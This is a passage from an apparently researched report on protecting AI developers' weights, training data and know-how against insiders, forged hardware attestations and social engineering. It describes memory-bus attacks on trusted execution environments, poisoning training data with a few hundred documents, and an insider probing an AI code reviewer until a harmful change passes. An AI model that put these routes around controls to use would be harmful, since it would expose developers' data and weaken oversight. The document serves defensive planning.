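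WireTap, developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads memory traffic. It works on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current one. According to SecurityWeek, the device can be built from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the team extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

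Much the same team then extended the method to DDR5, the newer memory, and called the result TEE.fail. It also costs less than $1,000, using secondhand equipment and simple tools, whereas earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such a set-up. Some companies that rely on TEEs had argued that these attacks were practical only in expensive laboratories. Chuang and colleagues built theirs partly to test that argument, and showed that it was wrong.

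| Study | Memory | Protection attacked | Hardware cost | What the researchers obtained | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Under €50 | Reading and writing of protected memory | Brief physical access to the server |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | The machine's attestation key | Physical access to the server |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD protected machine | Physical access and control of the operating system |

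The last column matters most for judging the danger. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack but notes that the attacker also has to compromise the kernel, the core of the operating system. Getting both physical and kernel access would be difficult for a burglar or a fake maintenance worker, but the company that owns the server already has both.

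The findings look solid. TEE.fail and Battering RAM both appeared at the peer-reviewed 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, according to the reference list in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology. Intel and AMD both thanked the researchers, and neither company disputed in its response that the attacks work.

### What a forged attestation means for rented GPUs

A developer who wants to train on rented GPUs without trusting their owner can upload an encrypted dataset and keep the key. The rented machine sends an attestation. If it indicates that a genuine processor is running the right software in a protected environment, the developer's software sends the key and training begins.

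An owner who has extracted an attestation key can write that statement himself. Because the signature is valid, the developer's software accepts it and sends the decryption key to an unprotected machine. The owner can then read the whole dataset, and the weights as training produces them. He could also change records before the model learns from them, and the developer would still have a signed assurance that the records were unaltered.

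Chuang and colleagues demonstrated most of this on real software, though not on a training run. They used dstack, a toolkit for running programs in Intel's protected virtual machines, to host a chatbot interface and a data-science notebook service. Both ran without any protection and still passed the checks for Nvidia's confidential computing. The team passed these checks by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, so they did not have to extract a key from an Nvidia GPU.

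An attacker can use a key stolen from one processor to sign statements for any other. He therefore doesn't have to break into the data centre where a developer normally trains. He can take the key from a genuine server, which anyone can buy, but he must still persuade the developer to send work to a machine he controls.

That is easiest on networks that let anybody offer computing power if their machine passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues point out that several blockchain services work this way, without knowing where the machines are. It is harder at a large cloud company, where a rogue employee would have to open a server in a guarded building. But a developer who rents from such a company is then relying on its locks and staff, and confidential computing was meant to make that reliance unnecessary.

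### The chip makers' answer

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that attackers with a device on the memory bus are outside the scope of this type of encryption. It said it had stated this in 2021 and did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. TEE.fail followed on 28 October 2025, and AMD announced the same day in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

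The companies are right that their technical documents excluded such attacks. But many customers bought the technology to avoid having to trust the machine's owner, and a guarantee that excludes people who can open the case is not much use for that. The technology still protects against other customers on the same server and against intruders who get in over the network, which are more common problems. The researchers' poster advises, "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud."

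A real fix would need new hardware. Intel has told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for robust hardware fixes as unrealistic as of 2026.

As a partial defense, Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, which gives additional protection against redirected addresses and so against Battering RAM. Intel doesn't claim that the mode helps against a device that only reads memory traffic, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 among the processors now vulnerable to that kind of attack.

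Other measures are meant to establish where the machine is. Some services now check that a processor is in a known cloud company's data centre, and a stricter version accepts only specific processors on an approved list. Either would stop an attacker with a server in his garage, but not an employee of the approved data centre.

Attackers may not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's older EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Anyone who still accepts attestations from those chips has to consider attackers who never had physical access to one.

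RAND's 2024 study, written before these attacks, includes confidential computing in its fourth security level, which is meant to stop most state operations. That level also calls for more guards, meticulous logs of everyone who enters and a ban on devices near the machines, and these measures now have to make up for a weakness in the encryption. Routine searches for unauthorised devices, which start at the third level, would miss an interposer unless somebody opened the server and checked the memory slots.

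None of the sources cited here reports any use of Battering RAM, WireTap or TEE.fail outside research. This is only modest reassurance, because a forged attestation from a rented machine would look valid to the developer. Thieves who get into a developer's own offices have little reason to attack the memory bus when they could look for an unlocked screen. The most likely person to use these methods is the owner of a rented machine, who can open it at any time without being watched.

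## Limiting what any one person can take or change

An attacker who deceives an employee, or gets hired as one, acts with an employee's permissions. Even if a company can't tell the attacker from a legitimate employee, it can limit how much anyone can copy or alter alone. But several of the usual measures only hinder theft, so data that is closely guarded against copying may still be open to tampering.

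### Permissions that expire

To apply least privilege, a company has to work out what each job requires. A labeller might see one batch of examples, while a researcher might read a whole dataset without being able to change it. Hawkins's exercises showed that separating read access from write access does the most to prevent poisoning. This is practical because many people need to read training data but few need to edit it.

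Access can also be set to expire automatically. An engineer requests a dataset, states the task and gets access for a few hours. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this just-in-time access. Suppose a researcher uses a dataset for two of the 168 hours in a week. With permanent access, an attacker who stole the researcher's login could reach the dataset at any time. If access expired after each use, an attacker who stole the login at a random moment would have a 1 in 84 chance of finding the dataset open.

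Expiring access does much less to stop an attacker who can wait, because a trojan on the researcher's laptop can stay idle until the researcher next opens the dataset. It also doesn't protect copies already saved elsewhere, and permissions pile up again when people change projects and nobody removes the old ones.

A company can check for overly broad access by counting the people who have it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors have each type of access to their internal models. Counting who can access datasets and design documents would be just as useful. At Google, such a count would have shown that more than 160,000 people could open many of the files Linwei Ding took.

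### A second person for exports and changes

With two-person authorisation, one stolen account or disloyal employee is not enough to take or change protected material. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company does this for model weights. An employee who needs access gets temporary permission by using a physical security key, giving a reason and getting a second person's approval at the time of the request.

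A company could also require a colleague's approval for exports of training data and for changes to the data or the code that processes it. The approval has to cover the exact file, or the requester could swap the file after the colleague approves it. Software can prevent this by calculating a fingerprint of the approved file's contents and releasing only a file that matches it.

The approval rule works against theft only if the other ways of taking data out are blocked, because a thief like Ding does not ask anyone to approve an export.

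How well a second person's approval protects against poisoning depends on what that person has to review. A colleague can read a change to a cleaning script in a few minutes, but nobody can read a hundred million new documents to find 250 poisoned ones. Approval of a large batch of data therefore mostly confirms who is adding it and where it came from, and is only weak evidence that the contents are harmless.

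Reviewers may also approve requests without checking them. Someone who gets thirty legitimate requests a day from trusted colleagues has little reason to study each one. A company can watch for this by counting how often reviewers refuse, or by occasionally submitting a request that they should refuse.

Two insiders working together can also approve each other's requests if they choose their own reviewers. If there are a hundred authorised employees and software picks the reviewer at random from the other 99, a request by one of the two reaches the other about 1 percent of the time. But a randomly chosen reviewer may know too little about the project to spot a bad request.

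The rule also doesn't protect against changes that bypass review. In May 2025, someone got around xAI's existing review process for Grok's prompt. At ByteDance, the altered code was allegedly in an installed copy of PyTorch, which the team would not have reviewed.

Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, so that reviews don't slow its engineers too much. An automated reviewer can read every line no matter how many requests arrive. But an insider with access to the same model may be able to test variations of a change in private until one passes, which would be riskier to try with a colleague.

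### Dividing the work into compartments

Compartmentalisation limits what people know as well as which files they can open. A company divides its projects into groups, keeps a list of who belongs to each and stops information from moving between the groups. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted strongly agreed that developers need compartmentalisation to protect their methods, because a method can leak through a short conversation.

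Compartmentalization also limits the damage from someone who gets through the hiring checks. A planted employee in one compartment would learn about only one part of the company's work, even if nobody ever identified them.

Compartments are much less effective against poisoning than against theft. If ten teams each hold a tenth of the training data, a thief in one team gets only a tenth of it. But a poisoner in the same team can still add 250 documents, which were enough to poison models of every size that Souly and colleagues tested. Anyone who can write to any part of the data may therefore be able to affect the whole model. Compartments could also make poisoning harder to discover, because fewer colleagues would look at each part.

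Shared systems can undo the separation between compartments, because administrators and backup services often have access to all of them. A newer problem, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, is that an internal AI tool with access to the whole codebase may show people information from compartments they don't belong to. Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan used such tools at OpenAI to ask about executives' meetings. A safer tool would search only the files the user can already open.

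### Caps on outgoing data and closed environments

A cap on outgoing data limits how much can leave a protected network in a given time. Anthropic introduced preliminary caps on the systems that hold its model weights. It wants to make the caps low enough that an attacker who had broken in would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed. The work was also useful because it required the company to find out how data was leaving its systems.

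A cap on outgoing data protects large datasets better than small ones. If the whole network is limited to 100 gigabytes a day, an attacker would need 600 days to send out the 60 terabytes of text in the earlier example, but less than half an hour to send out the two-gigabyte fine-tuning set. The cap has to cover the whole network because, with a separate allowance for each account, an attacker with ten accounts could take ten times as much. It doesn't stop someone from carrying drives out of the building, or prevent poisoning, since the attacker is then sending data in.

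A closed working environment can protect smaller datasets. The data stays on the company's servers, and researchers work on it through a window on their screens. The company switches off downloads, copying and pasting, and printing, and somebody checks the results before they leave the environment.

Limiting what one person can take works particularly well for model weights. RAND explains that most people who use weights don't need to read the whole file freely, so a company can give them an interface that is hard to copy from. Training data is harder to restrict because researchers need to read examples to understand what a model is learning. A company could still show them a few hundred examples at a time and let their programs process the rest.

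A closed environment would have made Ding's method much slower. Without copying and pasting, he would have had to retype his 40 or so pages a day, some 20,000 words, which takes more than eight hours at 40 words a minute. But he could have photographed the same pages in a few minutes, which no computer setting prevents. A dishonest researcher could also write a program that hides training data inside an innocent-looking result, such as a small model, and a reviewer would find the hidden data hard to detect.

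These environments hinder poisoning only if researchers work on a read-only copy. The company then needs a separate, closely reviewed process for changing the original.

### Signed records of where data came from

A company can record where each piece of data came from and who has altered it since. Whenever a person or program collects, cleans or relabels data, software creates an entry and signs it with a secret key. In simplified form:

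record = sign(key, input fingerprint, script fingerprint, output fingerprint, time)

The output fingerprint from one step should match the input fingerprint of the next. Changing a single letter in the data changes its fingerprint, so software can compare the two fingerprints before training starts and stop if they differ. A signed fingerprint would have exposed the replaced file in Hawkins's poisoning exercise if the company had checked it when loading the model.

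Signed records help a company recover after poisoning, though they don't prevent anyone from copying data. If the company discovers that an employee was an impostor, it can find every file that person's account changed and rebuild the dataset from an earlier version. Without the records, it would have to search the whole dataset.

But a valid signature proves only that somebody with the key made the change. If a developer collects a poisoned web page, the record will show the correct address and collection time, but not that the page was poisoned. A disloyal employee can sign a harmful change with their own key, although the record will identify them. A trojan on an honest employee's computer may be able to sign one too, and the record will then wrongly identify that employee. The company should keep the records where the people who edit the data can't rewrite them.

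Developers have published more about signing software than about signing data. Under its 2025 measures, Anthropic requires cryptographic signatures on code changes in its most sensitive repositories. Its earlier plans, reproduced on a page about its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026), would also require software packages to carry information about their origin. Neither document describes an equivalent for training data.

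### RAND's five security levels

RAND combines measures like these into five security levels, one for each of its classes of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The 2024 study defined the levels for model weights, drawing on interviews with 32 experts. The 2026 report uses the same definitions for algorithmic know-how and adds further measures.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures for people | Measures for premises and devices |
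|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, basic access rules | Automatic screen locks, disk encryption |
| 2 | Most professional opportunists | Access by role, need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for leavers | Weights kept only on servers, secure disposal of hardware and documents |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour | No personal devices or removable drives, clean desks, searches for unauthorised devices |
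| 4 | Most standard state operations | Two people for the most sensitive work, travel rules, reporting of relationships | Biometric doors, checks on leaving, soundproof and radio-shielded rooms |
| 5 | Most top-priority state operations | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, nobody in two top compartments | Isolated and hardened buildings, living quarters on site, separate suppliers for each compartment |

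The screen locks, the rule about servers and the searches for devices come from the 2024 study. Most of the other measures come from the 2026 report, which covers people and rooms in much more detail because know-how exists in conversations and on whiteboards as well as in files.

RAND says that a system at each of the first four levels can "likely" stop the attackers matched to that level, but for level 5, the highest, it says only that someone could plausibly claim this.

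A company can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Training data could be divided in a similar way. The main training text is like weights in that it is large and easy to keep in one place, while a description of how the company filters that text is as easy to leak as any other know-how. Because both reports deal mainly with secrecy, a company that reached a high level could still have weak control over who edits its datasets.

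According to the 2026 report, the first two levels are ordinary good practice, and many leading developers may already meet them. Level 3 is the first designed to stop insiders. It noticeably limits daily work, but defence contractors and companies in regulated industries already accept similar limits.

### Why levels 4 and 5 would change the working day

At level 4, a researcher would work behind a biometric door in a room with no wireless internet, and they couldn't bring in a phone. To access the most sensitive material, they would need a second person to be present or to approve it. Guards would check them on the way out. They could work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. The company would restrict their foreign travel, review what they published and expect them to report certain relationships. It would also ban AI coding assistants that run on outside servers.

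Some of these rules are meant to reveal an insider rather than block one. Compulsory holidays, for example, give colleagues a chance to notice irregularities that the absent person was hiding. If ByteDance had sent each member of the Goku team away for a week without access, it might have noticed that the faults stopped when one of them was away. Managers can also give slightly different false details to different people and see which version leaks.

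Level 5 goes much further. Staff could do the most protected work only at approved sites, perhaps living there, and the company would enforce the rules even when its systems were down. RAND considers the ban on belonging to two top compartments especially difficult for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. For example, the next improvement may come from someone who understands both the data and the training method.

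Companies would probably need government help with parts of this, because a private employer can't grant a security clearance or look up an applicant in intelligence files. RAND also expects specialised buildings to need accreditation and perhaps government coordination, which can take years. It advises developers that may need these security levels to start planning their buildings, vetting and supply chains now.

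Some of the experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. Experience may explain part of the difference, since someone who has planted microphones will take them more seriously than someone who has spent a career fixing software. The recorder at OpenAI partly supports the intelligence specialists' view, but the company found it by searching the room, which doesn't require a shielded building.

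### What Anthropic has done about insiders

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the company's own scale, whose numbers don't correspond to RAND's. The company introduced more than 100 new controls, including the approvals by a second person, limits on outgoing data and signed code changes described above. It also allowed only approved programs to run on staff computers. About 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the 5 percent minimum it had expected to need.

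The standard protects model weights. Anthropic says its wider security programme covers customer data and other intellectual property, but describes that work only briefly. The company also listed areas it still had to improve, including exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

Anthropic left "sophisticated insiders" out of the standard. It defines them by their access, not their training, as anyone who has permanent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. A "basic" insider has no such access and can't request it. The standard therefore doesn't cover an ordinary engineer with a grudge who can request access. The two-person rule still applies to that engineer, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its measures as a whole would stop them.

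According to Anthropic, until 14 May 2025 the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company called the new exclusion a minor revision, but for anyone concerned about insiders it was a fairly large one, since the policy no longer covered the employees with the best opportunity to steal the weights.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole policy with a new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in which it separates recommendations for the industry from its own plans and promises regular reports on risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads it as keeping the ASL-3 measures and extending security to insider threats. On his reading, the industry recommendations include RAND's level 4 and protection against everyone in a company, including its chief executive.

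Anthropic had not reached that point itself. In its risk report of the same month, quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, it wrote that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope for ASL-3" because stopping them would take more investment than it had yet made. The two documents are consistent if Anthropic recommends the stronger protection for the industry but hasn't yet put it in place.

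GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explains the company's reasoning in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. It now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. thezvi objects that Anthropic should aim to do at least what it wants required of everyone. He has a point about insiders, because Anthropic could restrict its own staff's access further without waiting for a competitor, even if it may need other companies and governments to help it withstand a major state.

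### The warnings at OpenAI

In November 2026, after Alfozan's arrest, five people familiar with OpenAI's security told Reuters, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that employees had been warning managers since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Staff had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

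Their main complaint was that too many people could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, and anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged intruders, but an AI agent can now search through it.

In early 2023 or before, an outsider got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and took details of how the company designed its technology, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). The intruder didn't reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. The company told its staff in April 2023 but didn't tell the police, because executives didn't think a foreign government was involved.

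Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo that year called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members. He later said the company had fired him for raising such concerns, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI told Reuters that the intruder had seen only Slack channels open to the whole company. That is somewhat reassuring about its other systems, but it also supports the employees' complaint, because the open channels evidently contained something worth stealing.

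OpenAI disputes that the shared repository exposed its most valuable work. It says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither all its code nor its model weights. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show its security programme "doing its job".

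Some reporting supports the company's account. Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа* reports that OpenAI restricted discussion of its o1 model to vetted employees in certain parts of the office. It also reports that the company moved critical systems offline, put fingerprint readers on some doors and blocked unapproved outside connections. Both accounts may be true, because a company can restrict access to its newest model and still leave years of older code open to everyone.

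An outside test supports the employees' warnings. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that other researchers found ways to read employees' internal messages, and that the company at first disregarded those researchers.

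None of these accounts describes anyone taking or altering training data. They mostly cover who could read code and documents. They don't identify who could change the scripts that prepare OpenAI's training data, though that access would matter more for poisoning.

OpenAI had begun to respond before the articles appeared. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that it was also using AI models to search its own systems for excessive permissions. This is sensible, because an employee reviewing thousands of permissions by hand will miss some. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reports that after Reuters asked for comment, the company announced another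 round of security work with a start-up, Cathedral Systems, and raised its rewards for people who report flaws.

In late October, Cathedral said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of the company's models. Anthropic said the data included some business contact details and basic user account records. By either account, Anthropic's protections for its model weights didn't keep outsiders from reaching other data.

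### The cost in speed and openness

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. Executives also seem to have put speed first in a separate dispute about monitoring new models during tests. Frenkel and colleagues report that when two employees raised concerns, managers replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible to meet release dates.

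Waiting for approvals may slow researchers less than people fear. Suppose 300 researchers each make two requests a week and wait 20 minutes for each one. If they do nothing else while they wait, they lose 200 hours a week between them, or 1.7 percent of their time if each works 40 hours. This doesn't include the reviewers' time. Anthropic says its new rules for code changes didn't significantly slow its engineers, but it gives no measurements and has an interest in saying so.

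Compartments probably have larger drawbacks, and these are harder to measure. A researcher who can't see another team's failed experiment may spend a month repeating it, and nobody will record that month as a security expense. Researchers may also miss ideas they would have had from reading someone else's notes. AI companies inherited their habit of open discussion from universities and use it to attract staff, who can easily move to a competitor with fewer rules.

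RAND's experts largely agreed that strict measures were expensive and necessary against the strongest attackers. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption. No study cited here measures how much research a company loses at each security level, so executives who call security too slow and employees who call the slowdown acceptable are both relying on their own impressions.

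A company could begin by restricting who can change training data. This would slow down only the few researchers who need to change it, and it would help prevent poisoning, which is the harm a company is least likely to notice afterwards. Researchers could still read one another's work freely, but anyone who stole their passwords could read it too.

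## Preparing staff, checking identities and guarding premises

Restricting access limits the damage after an attacker has deceived someone. Companies also try to prevent the deception, usually by teaching staff to recognise it. Phishing training is one of the few such measures that researchers have tested in large randomised trials, and it has performed poorly.

### Eight months of fake emails at UC San Diego Health

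Between January and October 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre, sent its staff a simulated phishing email in each of eight months. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results for 19,789 full-time employees, whom the centre had randomly assigned to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page with either written advice or an interactive exercise, about either phishing in general or the email they had just fallen for. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an error message.

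The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a small but statistically significant difference. The wording of the email mattered far more. 1.8 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8 percent clicked on one about vacation policy.

For an attacker, this changes little. Suppose ten employees receive an email, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of clicking. Training lowers that to 8.3 percent. The chance of at least one click is then:

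without training: 1 − 0.900¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

with training: 1 − 0.917¹⁰ ≈ 58 percent

If the email is as tempting as the one about vacation policy, the chance is about 97 percent either way.

Part of the problem is that only people who click on a phishing email get the training, and most of them ignore it. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 percent of sessions. People who avoided one email often fell for a later one, and the share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from about 10 percent after the first month to 56 percent after the eighth.

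People who finished an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than people who left it unfinished. The exercise may have caused this, or careful people may be more likely to finish exercises. Written advice showed no such benefit. The centre's compulsory annual security course didn't seem to help either, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who were overdue for it.

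An earlier trial found that training made people click more. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun showed half of the participants a training page after they clicked. That half went on to click 3,593 times in total, compared with 3,087 for the other half. In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning people of the consequences of failing again. The useful part of training may be the reminder that phishing exists.

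More encouragingly, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that susceptibility fell by about half over six to eight months of continuous training, compared with a January test before training began. But nobody received the same email twice, and in San Diego the most tempting email drew 17 times as many clicks as the least tempting. The comparison over time therefore can't by itself show whether susceptibility fell because staff were better trained or because later emails were less tempting.

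Some people are consistently more likely to click on phishing emails. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied records of 17 campaigns among 19,341 university employees. Those who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for everyone else. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people, such as their jobs or technical knowledge, rather than from the effect of the previous click. Better technical protection for these employees' accounts could therefore do more good than training them again.

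These studies cover hospital, office and university staff, and none tests fake recruiters or strangers who ask questions at a playground. OpenAI's training goes beyond email. According to Mint, the company tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the kitchen or cleaning staff. Nobody has published a test of these rules, but they are easier to follow than advice on spotting a liar, because the employee doesn't have to judge anyone.

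### Login keys that work only on the genuine site

Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations may get more for their money from technical protection, including hardware login keys. A login key is a small device, or a protected part of a phone or laptop, that follows a standard called FIDO2. When an employee registers it with a website, it creates a pair of matching keys for that site's address. The private key stays on the device, and the site stores the public one. Logging in then takes four steps:

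1. The site sends the browser a random number.
2. The browser passes the number to the device, which the employee unlocks with a fingerprint or a PIN.
3. The device signs the number with the private key for that site's address.
4. The site checks the signature with the public key.

A fake page has a different address, so the device has no key for it and can't sign, even if the page has fooled the employee. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, quotes a draft US definition that requires such a login to resist phishing "without reliance on the vigilance of the subscriber".

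One-time codes are more common than physical keys but rely on vigilance, because an employee can type the six digits into any page. In 2022 attackers built a fake login page for staff at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, designed to send them passwords and codes before the codes expired. Three employees entered their passwords, but Cloudflare (2022) says the attackers couldn't log in because every employee uses a physical key. This is the company's own account, though it is consistent with how the keys work.

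In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) looked for ways to defeat FIDO2 keys and built two attacks. In one, they got a key to sign for a fake page, but only after redirecting the victim's traffic and installing a false certificate on the victim's computer. All the attacks they reviewed on the keys themselves needed malware, access to the device or an attacker nearby.

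Avoiding the key altogether is much easier. Many sites still accept passwords as an alternative, so an attacker can use a fake page to tell the victim that key login is unavailable and ask for the password. The attacker can then log in and register another key, which will still work after the victim changes the password. A company therefore gets the full benefit of keys only if it turns off password logins.

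An attacker could also call the help desk, claim to be an employee who has lost a key and ask for a new one. To reduce this risk, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) encourage people to register two keys, so that fewer lose access to their accounts. Anyone adding a key must first log in with protection at least as strong as the new key will provide, or the strongest the account already has. The account holder also gets a notice through a separate channel. Someone who has lost every key can recover the account by, for example, using a code saved in advance or proving their identity again. For accounts that can change training data, having employees prove their identity in person is worth the trouble.

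*USDA Stops Credential Phishing with FIDO Authentication*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, claims that attackers "still won’t be able to compromise the account" even when staff comply with them. That is true if the attackers only steal a password, but not if they install malware. iTnews' *Twilio phishers went after Cloudflare, but failed* reports that the fake Cloudflare page also downloaded AnyDesk, a remote-control program. An attacker who controls a data scientist's computer can wait for the data scientist to log in and then open the same datasets.

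Security keys don't stop willing insiders either, who log in with their own. A key also wouldn't have stopped the false remote workers, because the American helper looking after the laptop could have touched the key whenever the worker abroad needed it.

The other measures have different kinds of evidence behind them, most of it weaker:

| Measure | Type of evidence | What the evidence supports |
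|---|---|---|
| Phishing training after a click | Randomised trials | A small benefit at best, and more clicking in one trial |
| Feedback pages that urge people to report | Statistical analysis of one university's records | Less repeat clicking |
| Login keys | Analysis of the design, laboratory attacks, companies' own accounts | Strong protection against stolen passwords |
| Staff screening, behaviour monitoring, control of ports, protection of rooms | Expert opinion gathered by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Experts' view of what it takes to stop each class of attacker |
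| Call-backs, in-person identity checks, verified delivery addresses, overlapping labels | Reasoning from known cases | These checks would have obstructed particular attacks, by an unknown amount |

### Calling back, isolating code and listing approved platforms

When an unexpected request involves access, data or software, the employee can end the conversation and contact the supposed sender through a number or address found independently, such as one in the company directory. This works even against a convincing imitation of a colleague's face or voice, because the attacker does not control the colleague's phone. Jason Saayman, the axios maintainer, could have used the real company's website to contact the founder he thought he was meeting.

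A call-back doesn't help if the attacker has taken over the colleague's phone or account, or has deceived the colleague. Call-backs also have to be routine. A junior engineer will hesitate to call a director back if it looks like an accusation, but not if everyone has to do it for every data export.

Some staff can't refuse files from strangers, because reading error logs or trying out new models is their job. They can open such files on an isolated machine that holds no passwords, can't reach the company's network and is reset to a clean state after use. For their third security level and above, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend separate environments for copying outside code.

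The isolated machine protects the company only while the code stays on it. The Slow Pisces recruiters sent malware only to people they had validated as targets, so their project could have run harmlessly in a test and then attacked the same engineer's laptop the next day. Machine-learning code also eventually needs access to the training data. The company can then give it a read-only copy of the data it needs and block its internet access.

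A company can guard against fake workspaces, like those on Hugging Face and ChatGPT, by keeping an internal page that links to its genuine workspaces and lists approved platforms. Employees then join through the page and ignore invitations. The company has to approve new platforms quickly, because engineers may want to try a new tool every week. If approval takes a month, they will sign up privately, and the security team won't know where the data has gone.

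### Meeting the remote hire

A background check confirms that a named person exists. To hire safely, an employer also has to check that this person is the one who appears on the video call and later does the work.

Meeting in person connects the new employee to the identity documents and the interview. Before getting any access, the employee brings original documents to an office, or to an agent the employer trusts, and somebody compares the employee's face with the documents and with a recording or photograph from the interview. Workers who were abroad and had put their own photographs on other people's identities would have had to send an accomplice who also matched the face in the interview.

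Flying candidates in costs little compared with a bad hire. The AI defence contractor in the Massachusetts case lost about $183,000 in wages and other costs to three fake engineers. Flying all three to California would have cost a few thousand dollars.

One meeting doesn't establish who does the work later, especially if a group hires a fluent speaker to attend meetings. Managers can occasionally call without notice and ask the employee to explain some recent code. A poor answer is a reason to look further, not proof of fraud, because honest employees may also struggle to explain their code on the spot, particularly if an AI model wrote much of it.

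The employer should hand over the laptop at the meeting or send it only to an address it has verified. A mismatched address was a clue in the Massachusetts case, but many honest people move house or stay with relatives, so a mismatch should prompt another identity check rather than an automatic refusal. Checking the address also fails if the applicant gives the helper's address from the start and has matching documents.

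### Visitors, badges and hidden recorders

An attacker dressed as a cleaner or technician relies on employees feeling that it would be rude to question them. A company can avoid depending on individual employees to challenge strangers by having reception register every visitor, confirm the appointment with a named host and issue a badge that expires the same day. If a maintenance worker turns up unannounced, reception can call the contractor on the number in the contract. Somebody should accompany visitors near servers or desks where people work on training data.

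Companies need to check that the person using a staff badge is its owner. A gate that admits one person at a time and shows a guard the badge owner's photograph would catch someone using a colleague's badge, as someone did with Linwei Ding's during his absences. Google already compared badge scans with login locations. A company could also compare them with approved travel, and look for days when a badge was scanned at the entrance but its owner's account did nothing on the office network. Many of these days will have an innocent explanation, such as a full day of meetings, but a run of them during a trip abroad would be hard to explain.

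OpenAI's search of its conference room shows that looking behind the furniture can find a hidden recorder. The more often a company searches, the less a recorder can collect. If someone plants one at a random time and a search always finds it, a weekly search leaves it in place for three and a half days on average, and a monthly search for about fifteen. Searches at irregular times work better than scheduled ones, because an employee who knows the schedule can remove the device the day before.

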